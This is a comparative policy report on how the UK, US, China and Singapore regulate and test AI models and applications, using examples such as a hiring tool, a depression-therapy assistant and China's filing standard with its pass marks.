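The committee's proposals would require everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. A single independent body would receive complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that high-risk systems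 might need approval before release.

The committee would also ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, among the proposed bans. The details would follow a public consultation.

The applicant in Birmingham would benefit mainly from having a regulator responsible for hiring tools. That regulator could question the model's developer as well as the employer, if Parliament gave it the power. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country, including the UK, had an approach fit for purpose, so a copy of the EU's law would presumably not satisfy him.

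### The case for sector regulators

The government has argued that existing regulators understand how people use AI in their own fields and can adapt more easily than a new law could. An earlier government set out this approach in 2023, citing flexibility, agility and the encouragement of innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The present government also wants a regime that "addresses risks and actively supports innovation", as quoted by Handley Gill, a consultancy that gave evidence to the committee.

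Some regulators gave the committee evidence that supports the government's case. The ICO said that AI raised complex problems for data protection but that it did not consider them "insurmountable under the current legislation". At a hearing in February, regulators warned that new legal powers alone would not deal with the harms, and that they needed more money and closer cooperation. They have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but a new regulator would need the same scarce specialists and might recruit them from existing regulators.

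The response to Mythos Preview also counts in favour of sector oversight. Within three months of the announcement, the financial authorities had met the industry, issued a joint statement and assessed the risks to the whole financial system without needing a new law. A general AI regulator would probably have had to ask the Bank which shared suppliers mattered.

But finance is an unusually favourable example. Its regulators are well funded, they already require firms to prepare for cyberattacks, and they had an industry group ready to meet. Recruitment has nothing similar. Even in finance, everything depended on Anthropic agreeing to let the institute test the model.

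Parliament could make access to models compulsory without creating a single regulator, or create a single regulator without making access compulsory. Requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the institute, while leaving every application with its present regulator, would not help the applicant in Birmingham. It might also change how the institute works, because developers may speak less freely to an evaluator that can enforce the law. A single regulator without access to models could punish a company for a harmful product but would not be able to find the cause.

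The government once planned something close to compulsory rules for models alone. In the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws, it promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. A witness told the committee in October 2025 that the bill was running late and that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The 2026 speech instead contained a Regulating for Growth Bill, according to *AI*, a briefing by the campaign group Glitch.

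The government has two months, until mid-November, to answer the committee's 20 recommendations. It had not answered by 3 October, when *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) described the deadline. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is before Parliament, but it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member, and such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

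## United States: medical devices built on general-purpose models

The United States also has both a testing body without compulsory powers and regulators that can give orders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, which can consist entirely of software. Several states have passed their own AI laws, some of which bind model developers directly.

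Suppose a small firm wants to sell an assistant that treats depression through conversation. The firm buys access to a large developer's model through an API, writes instructions for the model, and adds a filter that alerts a clinician to signs of suicidal thinking. The assistant is a medical device because the firm intends it to treat a psychiatric condition, one of the purposes listed in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

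The model developer's own chatbot might have the same conversation with the same patient, but the FDA doesn't currently regulate commercial chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. In one study, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health.

### What the Center tests

CAISI is the former US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed in June 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024. CAISI still has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

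The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The work focuses on national security, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

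A test with the safeguards off is little use to the firm in Ohio, whose patients will talk to a model with its safeguards on. Some of the Center's work may be more relevant, because Microsoft expects its agreement to include assessing safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But even a thorough test of whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack wouldn't show how it responds to a patient who has stopped taking antidepressants.

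The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, is the closest thing to a formal route from CAISI to other agencies. Its members can take part in evaluations and give feedback. When the government set it up in November 2024, it included the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, but not the FDA. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has also worked on ways to evaluate AI with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government.

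None of these arrangements requires the Center to send its results to the FDA. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which leaves the decision to each agency. A newer, voluntary White House framework for testing models might go further, but outsiders can't tell. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or its starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

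### What the device's maker has to show

To sell a moderate-risk medical device, a company often files a 510(k), in which it argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nothing similar exists, it can ask the FDA to create a new category. The highest-risk devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

These routes suit software that gives the same answer to the same input, because its maker can test a representative sample of inputs and check each result. A depressed patient can type anything to an assistant built on a general-purpose model, and the assistant may answer the same sentence differently at different times. The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about this problem in November 2024, and a year later asked it specifically about mental health devices.

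In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess medical devices built on general-purpose models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA would assess the finished product as patients will use it, rather than the underlying model alone (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

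The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The assistant in Ohio would probably rank high on both. It may begin by explaining what depression is and end by telling someone to change their treatment. Its users are patients, who are less able than clinicians to recognise a bad answer. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the assistant added "talk to your doctor", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

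The approach borrows from how medical trainees are examined. Examiners don't test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet. They test a sample of competencies, and the FDA would do the same for devices. The ten competencies it lists include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty and working equally well for people with different dialects. An assistant would do badly if it missed a suicidal patient or sent every unhappy user to an emergency department.

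Tests of this kind can't fully predict what happens with real patients, so the agency would also want some clinical confirmation. The firm might run the assistant on old patient records, or alongside a clinic with its replies hidden from staff and patients. It could also hire actors to play patients, ask clinicians to judge how the assistant handles real cases, or run a clinical study. But in Bean and colleagues' British study, conversations with simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would fare, although that study used language models as patients, while the FDA has trained actors in mind.

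Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence a maker needs at each level of risk. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that a maker has to define what the device must achieve before setting a pass mark, and that the FDA paper gives no advice on how to do this for software whose outputs vary.

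### What the maker cannot find out

The firm in Ohio can test the model's answers, but it didn't choose the training data and can't inspect it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists other things the developer controls that affect safety: when the model refuses a request, what content it allows, how it formats its output and which version is running. If the model abruptly ends any conversation about self-harm, the firm will see this in its tests. But it may not learn what triggers the refusal, so it can't be sure it has tested every wording that would.

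The FDA was already considering this problem in 2024. One question for its advisory committee meeting that year was what information the agency should receive when the model underlying a device changes over time and little is known about its training data, according to Mondaq's *FDA Sets Date for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*. At the meeting, FDA scientist Aldo Badano listed models from outside the device manufacturer among the difficulties, RAPS reported.

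The discussion paper proposes a voluntary "master file" of confidential information that the model's developer would send directly to the FDA. The firm in Ohio would ask the developer for permission to refer to the file in its own application, and the FDA's reviewers could then read it without the firm seeing it. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to how the manufacturer of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company that uses it.

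The file might describe where the training data came from, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use. The firm would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes.

Master files would help most if the large developers submitted them, but the FDA acknowledges that these developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer with hundreds of millions of users may not want extra paperwork for a few medical customers. But a developer that submits a master file could attract device makers from competitors that don't. Under the EU AI Act, the developer would have to give its downstream providers some documentation whether or not it wanted their business.

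### When the developer updates the model

The developer can still replace the model after the device is cleared, and the firm's evidence would then be out of date. The firm can test the new version before switching if the developer keeps offering the old one for a while. But if the developer changes the model behind the same name without notice, patients may be using the new version before the firm knows about it.

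In the discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect such changes, and mentions technical controls and contracts with developers. Its options for handling a change range from a note in the maker's quality records to a new authorisation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An option between these is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker and the FDA agree in advance which changes the maker can make and what tests each must pass.

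Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, suggested in 2024 that makers repeat their performance tests every night. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of test patients who show signs of suicidal thinking, and an update raises this to 3%. If the firm runs 200 new conversations with such patients each night, it would expect 2 misses before the update and 6 after it. If it investigates whenever there are 6 or more misses in a night, it has a 56% chance of noticing the change on the first night and a 91% chance within three nights. It would also have a false alarm about once every two months.

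Three nights is quick for medical regulation, but if 500 real patients with suicidal thoughts use the assistant each night, the update causes about 10 extra misses on the first night alone. Testing a new version before any patient uses it would be much safer, but the firm can do that only if the developer gives notice and keeps the old version running.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch measures one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also admits that the change would save its clients money. The argument is good for errors that a clinician can catch and correct, but much weaker for a product used by suicidal patients at home, where monitoring may find the failure only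 after someone has died.

Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. She says the agency has previously offered to accept evidence gathered after sale in place of evidence gathered before it, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that makers should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". Unlike large academic hospitals, patients who use the assistant at home can't check for themselves whether it works well.

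### Whether the FDA has authorised such a device

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. This seems to conflict with an account from UpDoc, which makes software for people with type 2 diabetes. The company received FDA clearance in December 2025 and announced it in June 2026. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc described its product as the first medical device software to use large language models that talk to patients.

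The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. A doctor sets an insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar and symptoms by voice, text or other means, and the software calculates the next instruction from the doctor's rules. UpDoc argued that its product was equivalent to d-Nav, an older system with the same intended use.

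The summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable". The FDA relied instead on documents about the software's design and testing, and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous mistakes. Innolitics interprets the decision as clearing a device that converses with users but follows a fixed protocol internally. That may explain why the health department doesn't count it as a generative AI device, although neither the department nor the FDA has confirmed this.

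UpDoc's change plan lets the company adjust default values, add insulin products and offer the app in languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, as long as every change leaves the dosing logic fixed and passes all the automated tests. None of the listed changes covers replacing a language model. The plan treats a new language as a change to the user interface, which makes sense for translated menus. But a new language could introduce new errors if a language model has to understand what a patient says in Mandarin, for example.

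The firm in Ohio could learn little from this case, because UpDoc can keep the language model out of the insulin calculation, whereas an assistant for depression treats patients through the conversation itself. The FDA had approved no generative AI tool for mental health by December 2025, according to Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), and the health department's statement implies that this was still true in September 2026.

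Patients can nevertheless use at least one such product. Under a pilot scheme called TEMPO, the FDA lets selected companies collect data on patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The scheme could produce the evidence the FDA lacks, but some patients will use the products before the agency has reviewed them.

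The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to tools from Cognita and Aidoc that draft reports on chest X-rays. This status gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and review but doesn't allow it to sell the tool, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A radiologist will check each draft, which makes these tools easier to assess than an AI therapist that works alone.

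Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of responses to the new paper before the comment period ended on 19 October 2026, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance. That could take years, since the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and the main guidance followed several years later.

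### Washington for models, states for uses

The FDA's authority covers the whole country, but most other uses of AI, including hiring and insurance, come largely under state law or a mixture of state and federal law. Some politicians and technology investors want Congress to divide authority so that the federal government regulates how companies develop models and states regulate how people use them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws, such as those against fraud.

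The best argument for this is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train a different one for each state, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for everyone. The federal government also has the classified facilities and specialists needed to test for weapons risks, which no state is likely to match. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, made a similar point about medical devices, telling MedTech Dive that companies would face a patchwork of rules without leadership from the FDA.

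The main objection is that the federal government has little to replace the state laws with. CAISI tests only what developers agree to show it. If Congress barred states from regulating model development and passed no rules of its own, no American authority would have a specific power to make a developer assess a model for catastrophic risks. Products would still have to meet state law, but many of their makers couldn't change the models inside them. This would resemble the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' game.

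For the assistant in Ohio, the current arrangement is almost the reverse of the proposal. The federal government decides whether the firm may sell the product, and states have passed the laws that bind the model's developer.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
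| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Annual audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

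These laws would do little for the assistant's patients. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that gives bad advice to one depressed patient at a time wouldn't meet that definition, no matter how many patients it advised. The firm would benefit somewhat from the reports that developers must publish when they release a new or substantially modified model. But developers can publish these reports on the day of release, which would leave the firm no time to test.

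States also regulate uses of AI in mental health. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among several states that have addressed the issue. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, though licensed professionals can still use it for administrative and some supporting work. A voice agent like Limbic's could therefore be acceptable under the FDA's pilot but illegal in Illinois.

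Federal law may override some state rules on medical devices, because states can't impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older product. In 2008 it used this rule to block a lawsuit over a device that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. It is unclear how courts would treat a state ban on a product that the FDA had let onto the market without review.

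Congress has not enacted the wider proposal to divide AI law between the federal government and the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a national law for Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the state laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

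On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on the most advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Illinois will require a similar outside auditor from 2028, whereas the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord left the FDA's powers and the state laws unchanged.

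## China: national filing of models, provincial registration of applications

In China, testing before release does not depend on the developer's consent. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete one of two procedures. DeepSeek's chatbot and the voice assistant in Mercedes-Benz cars have both been through one.

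A service with its own model goes through filing (备案), which ends with a decision by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. An application that calls an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, goes through registration (登记) with the CAC's local office, usually the provincial one. The CAC (2026) confirmed in November, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, that this division still applied. English-language reports often use "registration" for both procedures.

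### From the first form to a filing number

In *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, Guangzhou's city government explains to local companies how to make a filing. The company first gets a form from the provincial office, then assesses its own service and writes a security assessment report. It submits the form and report with its user agreement, its privacy policy, the rules its staff follow when they label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

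The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional content checks switched on and one with them off. The second kind should let officials see what the model produces without those checks, which makes this part of the procedure similar to a model-level evaluation.

The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own security tests. If the service fails, the company has to correct the documents or adjust the model, then resubmit. If it passes, the office sends the case to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. The company then receives a filing number or has to start again. In Beijing, the average filing took two months in early 2026, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026).

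### What a model has to pass

The Guangzhou guide doesn't specify which questions officials ask or how many answers must be acceptable. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, is more precise. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but the introduction states that the standard supports filing, registration and testing. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

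| What the assessor checks | Smallest question set | Smallest sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all the risks, in both checks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
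| Whether training data contain illegal or harmful material | None | 4,000 items of each type checked by people, and 10% of all data by software | At least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to software |

Eight of the 31 risks, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, concern what the standard calls socialist core values. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filter has changed it.

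The third test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. It uses questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

Each of these pass marks applies to a score averaged over many risks, so a model can pass while failing badly on one of them. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted question sets and includes the minimum number of questions on ethnic hatred, which is 50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse. Random samples from the two sets would contain about 25 and 12 of these questions, respectively. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5% on content and 96% on refusals, and pass both tests. Officials might still reject the model after their own tests, but the standard's pass marks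 wouldn't require them to.

The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. It is less clear how often the authorities review a service again. The CAC's November notice recorded a change to the filing information of only one service in September and October, when more than 1,100 were already on file. Some of the others must have updated their models in those two months, so most updates are probably assessed only by the company. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

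### What an application takes over from the model

If a firm in Chengdu builds a medical assistant for patients on a model that another company has filed, it needs to register the assistant but doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. The provincial office relies on the model's existing clearance, which covers its training data and the tests of its output. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, registration concentrates on who runs the new application, which model it calls, what service it provides and how the firm will meet its own safety duties.

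These duties include preventing illegal content, protecting personal information, labelling AI-generated output and handling complaints. The assistant must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so patients and officials can find out which model it uses, which is often difficult elsewhere. If the model proves faulty, a regulator could use these records to find other products that may share the fault. Under the EU's documentation duty, the downstream provider gets more technical information, but there is no public list of this kind.

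The assistant inherits a clearance that mostly covers content. Nobody has tested whether patients describe their symptoms fully or understand the advice. Participants in Bean and colleagues' British study had trouble with these steps. For medical information and psychological counselling, the standard requires protective measures suited to the level of risk, but it sets no clinical pass mark.

A firm that changes the model can lose its right to use the shorter procedure. Writing a system prompt or connecting a retrieval database normally doesn't affect the model's clearance. If the firm trains the model further and ends up with a distinct model under its own control, it may need its own filing. A firm that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers will usually need one too. According to Mondaq, the public rules don't specify how much further training triggers a new filing. Officials instead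 consider whether the weights or the model's abilities have changed substantially, and who controls the result. They could therefore require a filing after an amount of training too small to reach the EU's computing-power threshold.

The CV-screening tool may fall outside both procedures. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) points out in *外资企业大模型落地中国* that the rules treat a model that only classifies, searches or ranks in the background differently from one that generates content for users, so a tool that only scores applicants might not count as a generative AI service. Even if the tool also summarises each CV, an employer that uses it only internally is not offering it to the public. Lawyers disagree about whether a software firm that sells such a tool to many employers is doing so. A hiring tool that discriminates could therefore go on sale without taking China's content tests,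 even though discrimination is one of their main subjects.

Some companies have assumed that they had no procedure of their own to complete if they used a filed model's API. In a case that Mondaq describes, a local office rejected this argument and made the company correct its position. In April 2026 the authorities began a national campaign that made missing filings and registrations an early priority. In its first phase they acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products for breaking various rules, but the total doesn't show how many lacked a filing or registration.

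### More filings than registrations

The authorities publish running totals for both procedures.

| Date | Services filed | Added since previous date | Applications registered | Added since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 | 330 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 | 955 | 520 |

The 2024 totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and subtracting that year's 238 new filings gives the total for 2023. The 2025 totals are the totals at the end of April 2026, 868 filings and 530 registrations, minus those added in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 48 new filings and 46 new registrations for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert's entry for March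 and April lists another 72 and 49. That leaves 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The filing total is consistent with China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

China has about four filings for every three registrations. Registrations would far outnumber filings if many applications were built on a few models and the two procedures neatly separated models from applications. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the totals don't count models or companies. The law's unit is a service, and one model can be part of several filed services.

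Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz's assistant went through national filing and reviews by several authorities. Registration might have seemed the obvious route because the assistant relies on Skylark, a model from ByteDance. Apple's AI service for phones needed a further filing when the company extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经 (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, although someone evaluating only the model would have had little reason to consider the device.

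Registrations may be catching up. Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October 2026, more than in the previous four months combined. The campaign against unregistered products could be one reason. Many small applications are probably still unregistered, and others, such as tools for internal use, don't need to be registered.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone break into a network or build a biological weapon. A question about making explosives might come under terrorism or illegal content, and a model that answered it would lose a mark. But the test measures how often answers contain forbidden material, not how much a skilled attacker could achieve with the model, so it would miss an ability like the one Claude Mythos Preview showed in the British tests.

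The standard does require companies to audit the software they use to train a model, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and watch for malicious inputs. These security measures protect the model from attackers but do little to establish what attackers could do with it.

Neither the standard nor the Guangzhou guide makes any body responsible for testing dangerous capabilities. Developers and research institutes can run such tests themselves, but under these two documents a filing doesn't depend on the results. The closest thing to a further official check is in draft ethics rules from August 2025, described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Certain research projects, including those on highly autonomous decision-making systems, would need an expert review after an initial ethics review. The experts would examine whether and how a project should go ahead, which isn't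 a substitute for testing the finished model on difficult tasks.

China could probably add such tests more easily than the United Kingdom could make them compulsory, because the CAC can already refuse to let a company offer a model to the public. But the Interim Measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a model used only internally, or offered only to customers abroad, wouldn't have to pass the tests. Some of the most dangerous uses of a model could take place inside the company that made it.

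### Foreign models in China

A foreign company that serves the Chinese public from servers abroad has to follow the same rules. If a foreign service doesn't comply, Article 20 of the Interim Measures requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take technical or other measures against it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider the filing and content control requirements hard for a foreign model to meet in practice. A Chinese firm can't register a public application built on an unfiled foreign model, because registration requires a model that is already on file.

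App stores can help keep such products out. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked licences required under earlier rules. The law firm Han Kun quotes the operator's explanation to developers in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

Foreign companies have therefore turned to Chinese models. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary filed Apple Intelligence in July 2026, and Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would be part of the service, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. BMW and Volvo also use Chinese models in their assistants. A product with the same name may run on different models in Shanghai and London, so a British evaluation of one model would be poor evidence about the other. Foreign models can still be available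 inside companies, since the Interim Measures generally do not cover a multinational's AI tool for its own employees in China, though data protection and other laws apply.

### Chinese open models abroad

A firm in Lisbon that downloads a Chinese model's weights gets little benefit from a filing in China. The filing doesn't permit the firm to do anything in Portugal, and the Chinese company's keyword lists and other filters may not come with the weights. The content test results might still be partly relevant, because they describe the model's unfiltered output. But the firm would need to see the assessment report, and the authorities publish mainly the service's name and filing number. A high score would also partly reflect how well the model follows Chinese political rules, which a Portuguese customer might consider a defect.

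China's commerce ministry runs a separate procedure for sending AI technology abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. A week later, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the formalities for open release and overseas licensing, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. This procedure is also called 登记 (registration), but it is unrelated to registering applications and doesn't involve a safety test.

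The proposed controls would leave much of this trade unrestricted. The ministry said that Chinese companies could keep serving foreign customers through APIs and websites even if the underlying model was subject to control, according to World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*. Most open releases would need only a quick declaration, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The Lisbon firm could therefore keep using weights it had already downloaded. If it sold a hiring tool built on them, it would be responsible for showing that the tool met EU law, regardless of the model's score in China.

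## Singapore: testing applications where no frontier model is built

Singapore is in the same position as the firm in Lisbon. Its hospitals, banks and airport use models from abroad, and no company headquartered there trains frontier models, the most capable ones. The government has little influence over how foreign developers train these models but much more over the hospitals and banks that use them, so much of its guidance is about testing applications.

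### How the institute would test an application

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to begin by choosing the risks that matter for the particular use. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong. A customer-service chatbot with the same fault might invent a refund policy, and an agent that can make payments might refund the wrong customer. Evaluators should therefore ask what the application can do, what safeguards it has, and what would happen if a safeguard failed.

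Tests should closely resemble real use. Evaluators need to reach the application as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but disconnect it from live systems so that a test refund doesn't send anyone real money. For software that writes medical notes, the test cases should be summaries of realistic consultations, because multiple-choice questions would show little about how well it writes them. Tests should also include difficult cases and malicious users.

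The institute recommends combining methods to judge the results. Human experts are the most reliable but can't read everything. Fixed rules work for simple checks, such as whether an email contains a private address. Another language model can judge longer answers, but its results may vary between runs, or it may share the biases of the application being tested.

Evaluators testing an agent should also check how it reached the result and whether it did what it claims to have done. But if a task can be done well in several ways, a test that requires one exact sequence of steps will fail an agent that did it well in a different way.

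The institute doesn't set a universal pass mark. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the application's maker has to fix them and test again. For other failures, evaluators can compare the application with its previous version, a similar product, or a person doing the same work.

### Seventeen applications and their testers

Much of this advice builds on a pilot that the government announced in February 2025 (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications and 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). Two of the applications had two testers each, and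 one testing firm only gave advice.

About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions, including Germany, Hong Kong and the United States. Together, the organisations represented ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, although seven of those were trial versions or open only to selected users. Twelve of the 17 were for an organisation's own staff, and the other five were for customers or the public.

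The testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application, and they had to test the application as well as any model inside it. The risks they looked for varied widely.

| Application | A risk that mattered | How the testers approached it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Compared outcomes by sex, by race and by both together |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing reasonable questions | Measured how many refused questions it should have answered |
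| Customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Wrote hostile prompts specific to Malaysia |
| A manufacturer's internal knowledge bot | Leaking trade secrets | Tried to make it disclose confidential information |

The deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Public benchmarks were of little use in testing for these, because they don't cover a company's internal documents. The testers used benchmarks mainly to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They used test data specific to the application in about half of the cases, and simulated unusual situations in about half. Thirteen of the 17 pairings had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

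Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most testers also used language models as judges and had people check at least some of the verdicts. In four cases, testers struggled because they couldn't see enough of what happened inside the application.

The government did not ask for the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. As a result, the pilot does not show how many applications were safe or accurate. It is useful evidence about how to test an application, but the participants chose to join, and the testing firms had a commercial interest in showing that outside testing is worthwhile.

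### A hospital's summaries of colonoscopy reports

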